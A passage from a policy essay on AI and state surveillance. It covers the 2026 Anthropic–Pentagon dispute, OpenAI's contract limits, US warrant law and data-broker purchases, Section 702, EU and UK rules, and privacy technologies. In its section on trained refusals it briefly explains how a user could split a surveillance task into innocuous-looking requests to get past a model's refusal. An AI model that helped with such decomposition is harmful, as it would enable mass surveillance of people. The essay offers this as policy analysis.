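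Hegseth answered that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said the company's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If Michael is right, a commander under attack might have had to wait for permission from an unelected executive. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

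*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Joel Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, makes a more careful version of the argument. Thayer accepts that courts may review national security decisions, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

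This argument would be good under any president. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Another company might use the same power to protect a foreign customer or to bargain for weaker regulation. Anyone who fears that AI companies will rule governments should be somewhat uneasy when a company's chief executive sets limits on a government, even if the limits are good.

Despite the angry posts, Lin, Thayer and Anthropic all accept that the company can walk away and that the department can buy from someone else. The democratic argument justifies the department in rejecting a supplier's conditions, but it is a much weaker reason to punish the supplier, because civilian control of the military does not depend on whether an unrelated company can buy Claude.

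Congress is also part of the elected government. If Congress banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "any lawful use" would exclude it, and Anthropic would no longer need its own clause. Until then, Hegseth's rule mostly leaves the decision to the department that wants to use the technology.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Within hours of Hegseth's post, Sam Altman announced an agreement between OpenAI and the department. The company published excerpts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement's first version let the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only as far as existing laws and orders did.

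After widespread criticism, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the two sides added to it in early March. Under the new text, consistent with applicable laws, the system shall not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It also states that the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service unless the contract was changed again.

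This is broader than Anthropic's ban in some respects, because it covers domestic surveillance in general, not only mass surveillance, and explicitly mentions purchased data. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. It also says it runs the models only in the cloud, keeps its own safety systems, involves staff with security clearances, and could end the contract if the department broke it.

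The Electronic Frontier Foundation dismissed the new wording as "weasel words". Its objection to "intentionally" is serious, because intelligence agencies have long collected Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, and they describe this as incidental. If an agency gathered ten million messages from abroad and 200,000 of them involved Americans, it could ask an AI to summarise them all and maintain that it had not intentionally monitored any American.

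Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, said the original version gave OpenAI no free-standing right to prohibit otherwise lawful uses. The amendment improves on that only if a court or the department reads it as an extra promise rather than a restatement of the law. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" allows either reading.

Amodei was harsher, telling his staff in a leaked memo quoted in Lin's order that OpenAI's "safety layer" was "safety theater". He had just lost the customer to a rival, so his opinion should carry somewhat less weight. But a safety system that checks requests does have a weakness here, because it may receive a list of names and places with nothing to show whether they came from a foreign phone network, a data broker or a warrant.

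One possible advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that the company has a better chance of noticing violations, if its staff and software can really see what happens on its servers. Anthropic had no direct view of how the department used Claude, so it could have missed even an obvious violation. No outsider has published evidence of how well OpenAI's monitoring works.

### Contracts, policies and trained refusals

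These disputes involve three kinds of limit that people often confuse. A contract term is a negotiated promise that normally neither side can change alone. A usage policy is a set of rules that a company writes for many customers, who agree to it when they sign up or through a contract that refers to it. A trained refusal is behaviour that the developer trains into the model, which then declines certain requests whether or not anyone is watching.

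Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was a usage policy that the department's suppliers had accepted by contract. Lin stressed in the order that the company could not enforce it by technical means. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. An officer who asked Claude to sort Americans by their political views would have broken the agreement, but nothing would have stopped the officer unless Claude declined, and Anthropic might never have learned of the request.

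| Limit | What holds the customer back | Would the company notice a breach? | If the customer runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Its promise, and the threat of losing the service or being sued | Only if it can see the use or someone reports it | There is usually no negotiated contract |
| Usage policy | The same, under rules the company wrote | The same | The licence may include rules, but nobody can cut off the model |
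| Trained refusal | The model will not do the task | Often not, but the refusal works anyway | The customer can train the refusal away |

Training a model to refuse surveillance requests gives some protection that does not rely on the customer's honesty, but a user could get around it by splitting the work into requests that do not look like surveillance on their own. This is possible because the model's responses depend mainly on the material it is given at the time. It might refuse to "find everyone in Ohio who opposes the president", but the same user could ask it to rate the tone of each message towards the president, one at a time, and then use a simple program to sort the ratings by sender.

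Training a model to be more suspicious would catch more of these requests, but would also stop more legitimate work, as the health agency's problem with Claude showed. It would also leave more decisions to the model. A model that judges for itself which government orders are acceptable might refuse a tyrant's orders, but it might also refuse a lawful order that it had misunderstood. People who worry about AI ruling in its own right would want to limit how much a model decides for itself.

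The majority in the D.C. ruling treated Claude's trained restrictions as evidence that Anthropic could "manipulate" the product. This gives developers that want military customers a perverse incentive to put their limits in a contract instead of the model, although contract limits are easier to break unnoticed. Even that may not satisfy the military, since the dispute began over a contract term.

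### When the customer can go elsewhere

None of these limits applies to a model from a different company. Suppose five companies sell models good enough for mass surveillance, and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing to help. The chance that all five refuse is only 33%. If punishing one company frightened the others, and each company's chance of refusing fell to 50%, the chance that all five refuse would be only 3%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Henderson's warning about the next supplier matters more than Anthropic's own losses.

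Open-weight models make other companies' refusal even less important. A government could use one without signing an agreement, and could train away any refusals at little cost. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025 under a licence that does not prohibit surveillance. The best open models are only months behind the closed ones, and much surveillance does not need the best models, so a refusal by every closed developer would not delay a government for long.

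Switching still takes time. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and it had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for its clearance. A refusal might therefore delay a secret programme that has few approved suppliers. It can also draw attention to what a government wants to do. Without this dispute, OpenAI would probably not have published any of its terms, and critics could not have pressed it to improve them.

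A refusal can achieve more when no other company can supply the same data. In 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA had asked American phone companies for their customers' call records without a court order. Qwest declined, while AT&T was among those reported to have agreed. The programme continued, and in 2008 Congress gave immunity from lawsuits to companies that had helped with the agency's warrantless surveillance. But Qwest's refusal kept the NSA from getting its customers' records from Qwest, and no other company could supply them.

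If an AI developer refuses to supply a model for mass surveillance, the government can use another model. But the developer may also hold the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people, which no competitor can provide. Refusing to hand those over without a warrant would probably protect more people than refusing to supply the model.

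## Which laws and technical designs could keep informational power in check?

A company has a much stronger legal basis for refusing to hand over its users' conversations without a warrant if the law requires one. American law requires warrants for more kinds of data than it did a year ago, but officials can still buy much of the data they would need a judge's permission to demand. European law bans some uses of AI but largely exempts intelligence agencies. Technical designs can protect data even from officials who ignore the law, though each has weaknesses.

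### When does the US government need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search. To get one, they have to show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. If looking at a record doesn't count as a "search", police can usually get the record with much weaker justification.

In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that when the government got a person's records from a company, it often did not count as a Fourth Amendment search. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, traces this "third-party doctrine" to *United States v. Miller* (1976), about bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), about the phone numbers a person had dialled. The Court reasoned that people who share information with a company take the risk that the company will pass it on. Phones now send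 their owners' movements, web searches and messages to companies all day, so the doctrine covers far more of life than it did in 1979.

The US Supreme Court began to limit the third-party doctrine, under which people generally have no Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to companies, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from phone companies, using a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. Five of the nine justices held that this was a search, because the records gave an intimate picture of the man's life and nobody can realistically live without a phone. They left open whether obtaining a few hours of data would also be a search.

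The Supreme Court settled that question in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, witnesses and camera footage did not identify him. Police got a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to find every phone within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Google first supplied locations without names, then two hours of movements for a shorter list of phones, and finally the names of three people, including Okello Chatrie.

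Six justices held that the police had carried out a search. Google's Location History recorded a phone's position about 720 times a day, to within roughly 20 metres, while the records in *Carpenter* averaged 101 much less precise readings a day. The Court rejected the government's arguments that two hours was too short to matter and that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google.

Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision a modest extension of *Carpenter*, though it quotes Justice Samuel Alito's warning, in dissent, that the decision would "send seismic waves" through the law. "Modest" seems right so far, because the Court distinguished phone locations from bank records and dialled numbers, which still get less protection. It also compared Location History to the emails and photographs that people regard as their own even though Google stores them. Conversations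 with an AI assistant look similar, but the Court did not rule on them.

### One location record, from app to agency

Suppose Maria opens a free weather app in a clinic's waiting room. An advertising company's code in the app collects her phone's location and its advertising ID, a number that lets advertisers recognise the phone across different apps. The app also sells its advertising space in automated auctions, which send the ID and location to potential bidders. Bowman and Dwyer (2026), in *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data*, write that such auctions broadcast people's locations thousands of times a day. The record may pass through several companies before a data broker adds it to a database.

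The record doesn't include Maria's name, but her phone is at her address most nights. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times could single out 95% of them. An agency that subscribes to the broker's search tool can draw a line around the clinic on a map, list the phones inside, and track Maria's phone to her home.

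US government agencies can buy sensitive customer data from data brokers without a judge's approval. The Brennan Center's *Congress Should Pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act* explains that a 1986 privacy law bars phone and internet companies from selling such data to the government, but does not cover brokers, which barely existed at the time. A company can therefore sell the data to a broker, which can then sell it to a government agency.

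| How an agency gets Maria's location | Does it need a warrant? |
|---|---|
| It demands the record from her phone network | Generally yes, since *Carpenter* |
| It demands her Location History from Google | Generally yes, since *Chatrie* |
| It demands the record from the weather app's maker | Probably, by the same reasoning |
| It buys the record from a broker | No court has settled this, and agencies act as if the answer is no |
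| It searches her phone after arresting her | Generally yes, since *Riley v. California* (2014) |

*Surveillance for Sale* (Criminal Legal News, 2026) points out that *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned data that the government had compelled a company to produce. A court could decide that a voluntary sale is different. But *Chatrie* weakens the case for allowing the government to buy such data without limit, because the Court refused to treat people as having given up their privacy by letting a company hold their location data.

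The uncertainty has already affected one investigation. *Wyden, Cloud Secure Major Privacy Victory* (2026), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, reports that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) ran 341 searches with Webloc, a tool that draws on advertising data. In an arson case, investigators used it to look for phones near a defence contractor's offices. The prosecutor and the judge were uneasy that the ATF had obtained the data without a warrant, so the bureau got a court order for phone tower records. After Wyden and a Republican congressman, Michael Cloud, questioned the purchases, the ATF cancelled its contract in June 2026.

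Other agencies continue to buy Americans' data. The FBI's director confirmed in March that the bureau does so. In a letter, EPIC's *Close the Commercial Data Broker Loophole* (2026), privacy groups object to a multi-year deal that gives immigration officers access to CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters platform that can compile information on millions of people. Bowman and Dwyer estimate that federal agencies spend at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year on such data, but nobody has an exact figure. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a working group set up for the Director of National Intelligence warned that nobody in the intelligence agencies knew precisely what they had bought.

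The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would ban police and intelligence agencies from buying such records and prevent prosecutors from using any that agencies bought illegally. The House of Representatives passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Montana adopted its own version in 2025.

In March 2026 senators from both parties introduced the broader *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which has not passed either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) says the bill would require the government to get a warrant to obtain location data by any means, or to compel a company to disclose someone's web searches or chatbot conversations. But a company could still hand over chatbot conversations voluntarily, so the bill would protect them only if the company was unwilling to share them.

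### Messages collected from abroad

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a court order for each target. A special court approves the general rules once a year. Anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. If a target writes to Maria, the agencies collect her side of the conversation too, and the FBI can later search for her name without a warrant.

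Section 702 of FISA expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing court approvals remain valid until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives that date as 17 March 2027. The leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to restore the law before the newly elected Congress takes over, while Senator Wyden wants major reforms first. A warrant requirement failed in the House in 2024 on a 212–212 vote.

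If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally have to show a court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Covering 350,000 targets would require almost a thousand applications a day, so agencies would probably have to drop most of the targets.

The FBI reports that its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The official report calls the 2025 increase slight, although it was about a third. The totals may be too low. Liza Goitein of the Brennan Center told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches (Goitein, 2026).

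AI could make the number of searches much less informative, because a model might read a million messages to answer a single question from an officer, such as which people in the collection seem to be organising against a pipeline. A rule that required a warrant only for searches using an American's name or phone number might not apply, because the question contains neither. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would avoid some of this problem by requiring a warrant for access to Americans' messages, whatever the purpose. The Lobby News' *A bill to require a report on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a Senate bill that directly addresses AI and this kind of data, but the bill would only require a report.

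None of these proposals would require a warrant to read a foreigner's messages. People in Nairobi or Seoul who use American email services would have the same protection as before.

### What the EU bans, and whom it exempts

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates what people do with AI, whereas the American rules mostly concern how the government gets data. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and companies that break them can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide turnover.

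The EU's AI Act bans governments and companies from social scoring, which means using AI to rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies when the score leads to people being treated badly in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. A city could not refuse someone a flat because an AI gave them a low score based on their social media posts. But a bank could still use an applicant's record of repaying loans to decide whether to lend to them, because the data and the decision are related.

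Police may not use AI to identify people in public places in real time from their faces or other physical features, except for three purposes. They may use it to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of terrorism, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a court or independent authority has to approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours.

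The ban covers only real-time identification, which leaves a large gap. It would not have covered Artem Pugachev's case, because Moscow's police identified him from a recording after a march. The Act treats searches of recordings as high-risk instead of banning them. Once its rules for these searches take effect, police will need approval and a link to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person. A government can create that link by making a protest illegal. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned events like Budapest's Pride march and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended, though tens of thousands later marched.

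Some of the bans apply to inference. For example, nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based purely on their personality or profile, or to deduce someone's politics or religion from biometric data such as their face. The second ban does not cover a model that infers Maria's politics from her messages, because it isn't using biometric data. The EU's data protection law restricts such inferences, but it has its own exemption for national security.

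The AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an agency or a private contractor. An intelligence service could therefore have an AI read every message it held without breaking the Act, though other European law limits how it gets those messages. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments may order phone companies to keep everyone's location and call records only during a serious threat to national security, and only for a limited time.

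### Britain's exemptions

Britain is outside the AI Act. Its intelligence agencies have to follow a special part of the Data Protection Act 2018, but the same law lets them set aside most of its principles and people's rights when national security requires it. A minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive proof that the exemption is needed. Someone affected by the certificate can challenge it before a tribunal, but only if they learn of it. The exemption can also block inspections by the data protection regulator. In practice, this may be close to the EU's exclusion, except that the British agencies have to justify departing from rules that otherwise apply to them.

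Britain is stricter about collection. A minister and an independent judicial commissioner must both approve a warrant to intercept messages in bulk. But the rules introduced in 2024 are lighter for data that people hardly expect to be private. Once a commissioner has approved a category of such data, an agency can generally add datasets to it without asking again. These rules treat material people have made public as fairly harmless, even though AI can infer private facts from it. Privacy International's year-long investigation showed that outsiders also have little chance of finding out what the agencies do with the data.

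### Encrypting messages and keeping data on the phone

Laws restrain a government only while officials obey them or courts can enforce them. Some technical designs go further by ensuring that a company never has the data a government might demand.

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys that unlock a message, so the company that carries it sees only scrambled text. When a grand jury ordered the messaging service Signal to provide data on a user in October 2026, Signal could supply only the dates when the account was created and last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Most services keep more data than Signal, such as whom their users contact and when, and encryption does not hide this from the company.

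Police can get around the encryption by hacking or seizing either person's phone, or by persuading one of them to share the conversation. They may also find an unprotected copy in a cloud backup. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Soon afterwards, Apple stopped offering British users its strongest protection for backups. An AI assistant that summarises Maria's messages can also expose them, because it has to read them after her phone has decrypted them. If the assistant runs in a data centre, its operator may be able to read them too.

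Running the assistant on the phone solves that problem, because the phone doesn't have to send her questions or messages to anyone and the AI company has nothing to hand over. In December 2023, while Chatrie's case was still in the courts, Google announced a similar change to Location History. It would store the data on users' phones by default and encrypt any backups, so that it could no longer answer geofence demands for their histories. The change protected users from such demands before the Supreme Court had ruled, but it didn't stop weather apps from selling people's locations.

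Phones can run only the weaker models, however, and processing data on a phone protects its owner only if the software keeps the results there. A software update could start sending them elsewhere. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child abuse before uploading them to its cloud, but it abandoned the plan after critics warned that governments could demand searches for other material.

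### Hiding data from the people who run the computer

Confidential computing is meant to let people use a powerful model in a data centre without its operator being able to read their questions. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. Before sending anything, the user's phone requests a signed fingerprint of the program running there. If the fingerprint matches a published program that outsiders have checked, the phone encrypts the question so that only that program can decrypt it. Apple adopted such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024.

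This hides her question from the operator's staff and from hackers who break into the rest of the machine. However, she has to trust the chip's maker and the people who checked the program. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Jalen Chuang and colleagues extracted secret keys from such processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a dishonest operator has. A government could also order the company to run a program that keeps copies of questions. If phones accept only programs listed in a public log, outsiders might notice the new program.

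### Hiding one person in a crowd

Differential privacy allows people to publish statistics about a group while limiting what the results reveal about any member. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record, and a procedure M that uses some randomness to answer questions about them. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible answers S,

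Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

Suppose a survey asks 10,000 people whether they have attended a banned protest, and 2,000 of them have. Each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Protesters then say yes 75% of the time and everyone else says yes 25% of the time. The ratio of these two rates is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

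The survey should get about 3,500 yeses, 1,500 from protesters and 2,000 from other people. The researchers know the odds of the coin flips, so they can calculate the share of protesters as (0.35 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5, or 20%. Their estimate will usually be within two percentage points of the truth, but no single yes proves that the person who gave it protested.

A yes raises the chance that a given person protested from 20% to 43%, which may be enough evidence for a government willing to punish innocent people. If ε were 0.1, a yes would raise the chance only to about 22%, but the estimate of the share of the whole group that protested would typically be off by about eight percentage points. The protection also weakens each time a person answers. If someone answers ten such surveys with fresh coin flips and says yes eight times, the chance that they protested is over 99%.

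Here people add the noise themselves, so even the organiser never learns anyone's true answer. Many organisations instead collect accurate data and add noise only to the results they publish. That protects people from readers of the statistics, but not from the organisation or an agency that can demand the original records. Neither version prevents inference about people outside the data. If the statistics show that members of a hiking club often protest, an AI can infer that Maria, who belongs to the club, probably does too, even if she never answered the survey.

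### Recording every search

A tamper-evident log helps outsiders see what an agency does with data, which reduces the imbalance of knowledge between them. It does not hide the data from the agency. Each entry records who searched, what they looked for and why. The system then computes a hash, a short code that depends on the entry and on the previous entry's hash. If someone alters an old entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An agency that sends its latest hash to a court every day cannot secretly rewrite earlier entries, because the new hashes would not match the court's copy.

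Arranging the hashes in a tree makes checking quick. An inspector needs about 20 hashes to confirm that one search is among a million entries, because 2 to the power of 20 is just over a million.

A log of database searches cannot show whether an officer's stated reason is true, and it misses any search run on a copy of the database. If the officer searches by asking an AI model, the log would also have to record which messages the model opened, since the question might reveal very little. A stricter design would split the database's key between the agency and a court, so that neither could open a record alone. This would fail if the agency had kept an unlocked copy, and would do little good if the judge approved every search.

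### The security case, and the reply

Intelligence officials argue that strict limits could lead to deaths. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, the US government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. Investigators often lack probable cause when they most need to search. If a foreign hacker mentions an American company, for example, the FBI may need to look up the company's name to learn whether it is a victim or an accomplice. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, adds that Congress made more than 50 reforms to the system in 2024.

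They also have a legal argument. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the government does not need a warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax returns in a tax fraud case. It notes that the foreign intelligence court has ruled four times that such a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment.

The tax example partly supports the other side. In most non-tax criminal cases, federal law requires the FBI to get a judge's order to see a tax return that the government already holds. The courts also disagree. In a ruling released in January 2025, federal judge LaShann DeArcy Hall of New York held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching Section 702 data for a man's messages without a warrant, although she did not throw out the evidence.

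The 60% figure shows the value of collecting foreigners' messages, and a warrant rule for Americans would leave that collection in place. The FBI made about 20 searches for Americans a day last year, and a court could probably handle that many. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would also make exceptions for imminent threats to life and for people who consent, as a hacked company probably would.

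Investigators would still lose some early leads, and nobody knows how many. The Foundation for American Innovation expects investigations to become "marginally slower", but that is a guess. Even so, requiring a judge's approval to search Americans' private messages seems reasonable, especially when AI can read so many at once.

Encryption is a harder case, because a company cannot hand over messages it cannot read, even under a valid warrant. Police may lose evidence against terrorists and people who abuse children. But spies can also exploit access built for police. In 2024, American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into phone companies, and reportedly into the systems those companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. Police can still hack or seize a suspect's phone. Each phone takes effort, so this is practical for a few thousand suspects but not for a whole population.

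Better designs can also reduce the conflict. In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (2014), Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum proposed a way for police to find phones that had been near several bank robberies without identifying the owners of all the other phones nearby. Several agencies would each hold a key, and they would have to cooperate to decrypt the few numbers that appeared on the lists from every robbery.

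Most of these measures limit the collection or search of records, but few limit what can be inferred from them. So once an agency has the records and permission to search them, it is usually free to draw whatever conclusions an AI suggests.

| Measure | Step it mainly interrupts | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant to demand phone locations (*Carpenter* and *Chatrie*) | Collection | Buy the data |
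| US ban on government purchases (proposed) | Collection | Ask a company to volunteer data the ban does not cover |
| UK approval of bulk warrants by a minister and a commissioner | Collection | Use datasets under the lighter rules |
| End-to-end encryption | Collection | Hack a phone, or use records of who contacts whom |
| Processing on the user's device | Collection | Change the software or seize the device |
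| Confidential computing | Collection by the operator | Attack the chip or change the program |
| Differential privacy | Linking results to a person | Demand the original records |
| EU limits on live face recognition | Linking a face to a name | Search a recording later |
| EU bans on predicting crime from a profile alone and deducing politics from faces | Inference | Infer politics from messages, or claim national security |
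| Warrant to read Americans' messages from Section 702 (proposed) | Search | Claim an emergency |
| Tamper-evident log | Search, by exposing misuse | Search a copy, or give a false reason |
| EU ban on social scoring | Action | Claim national security |
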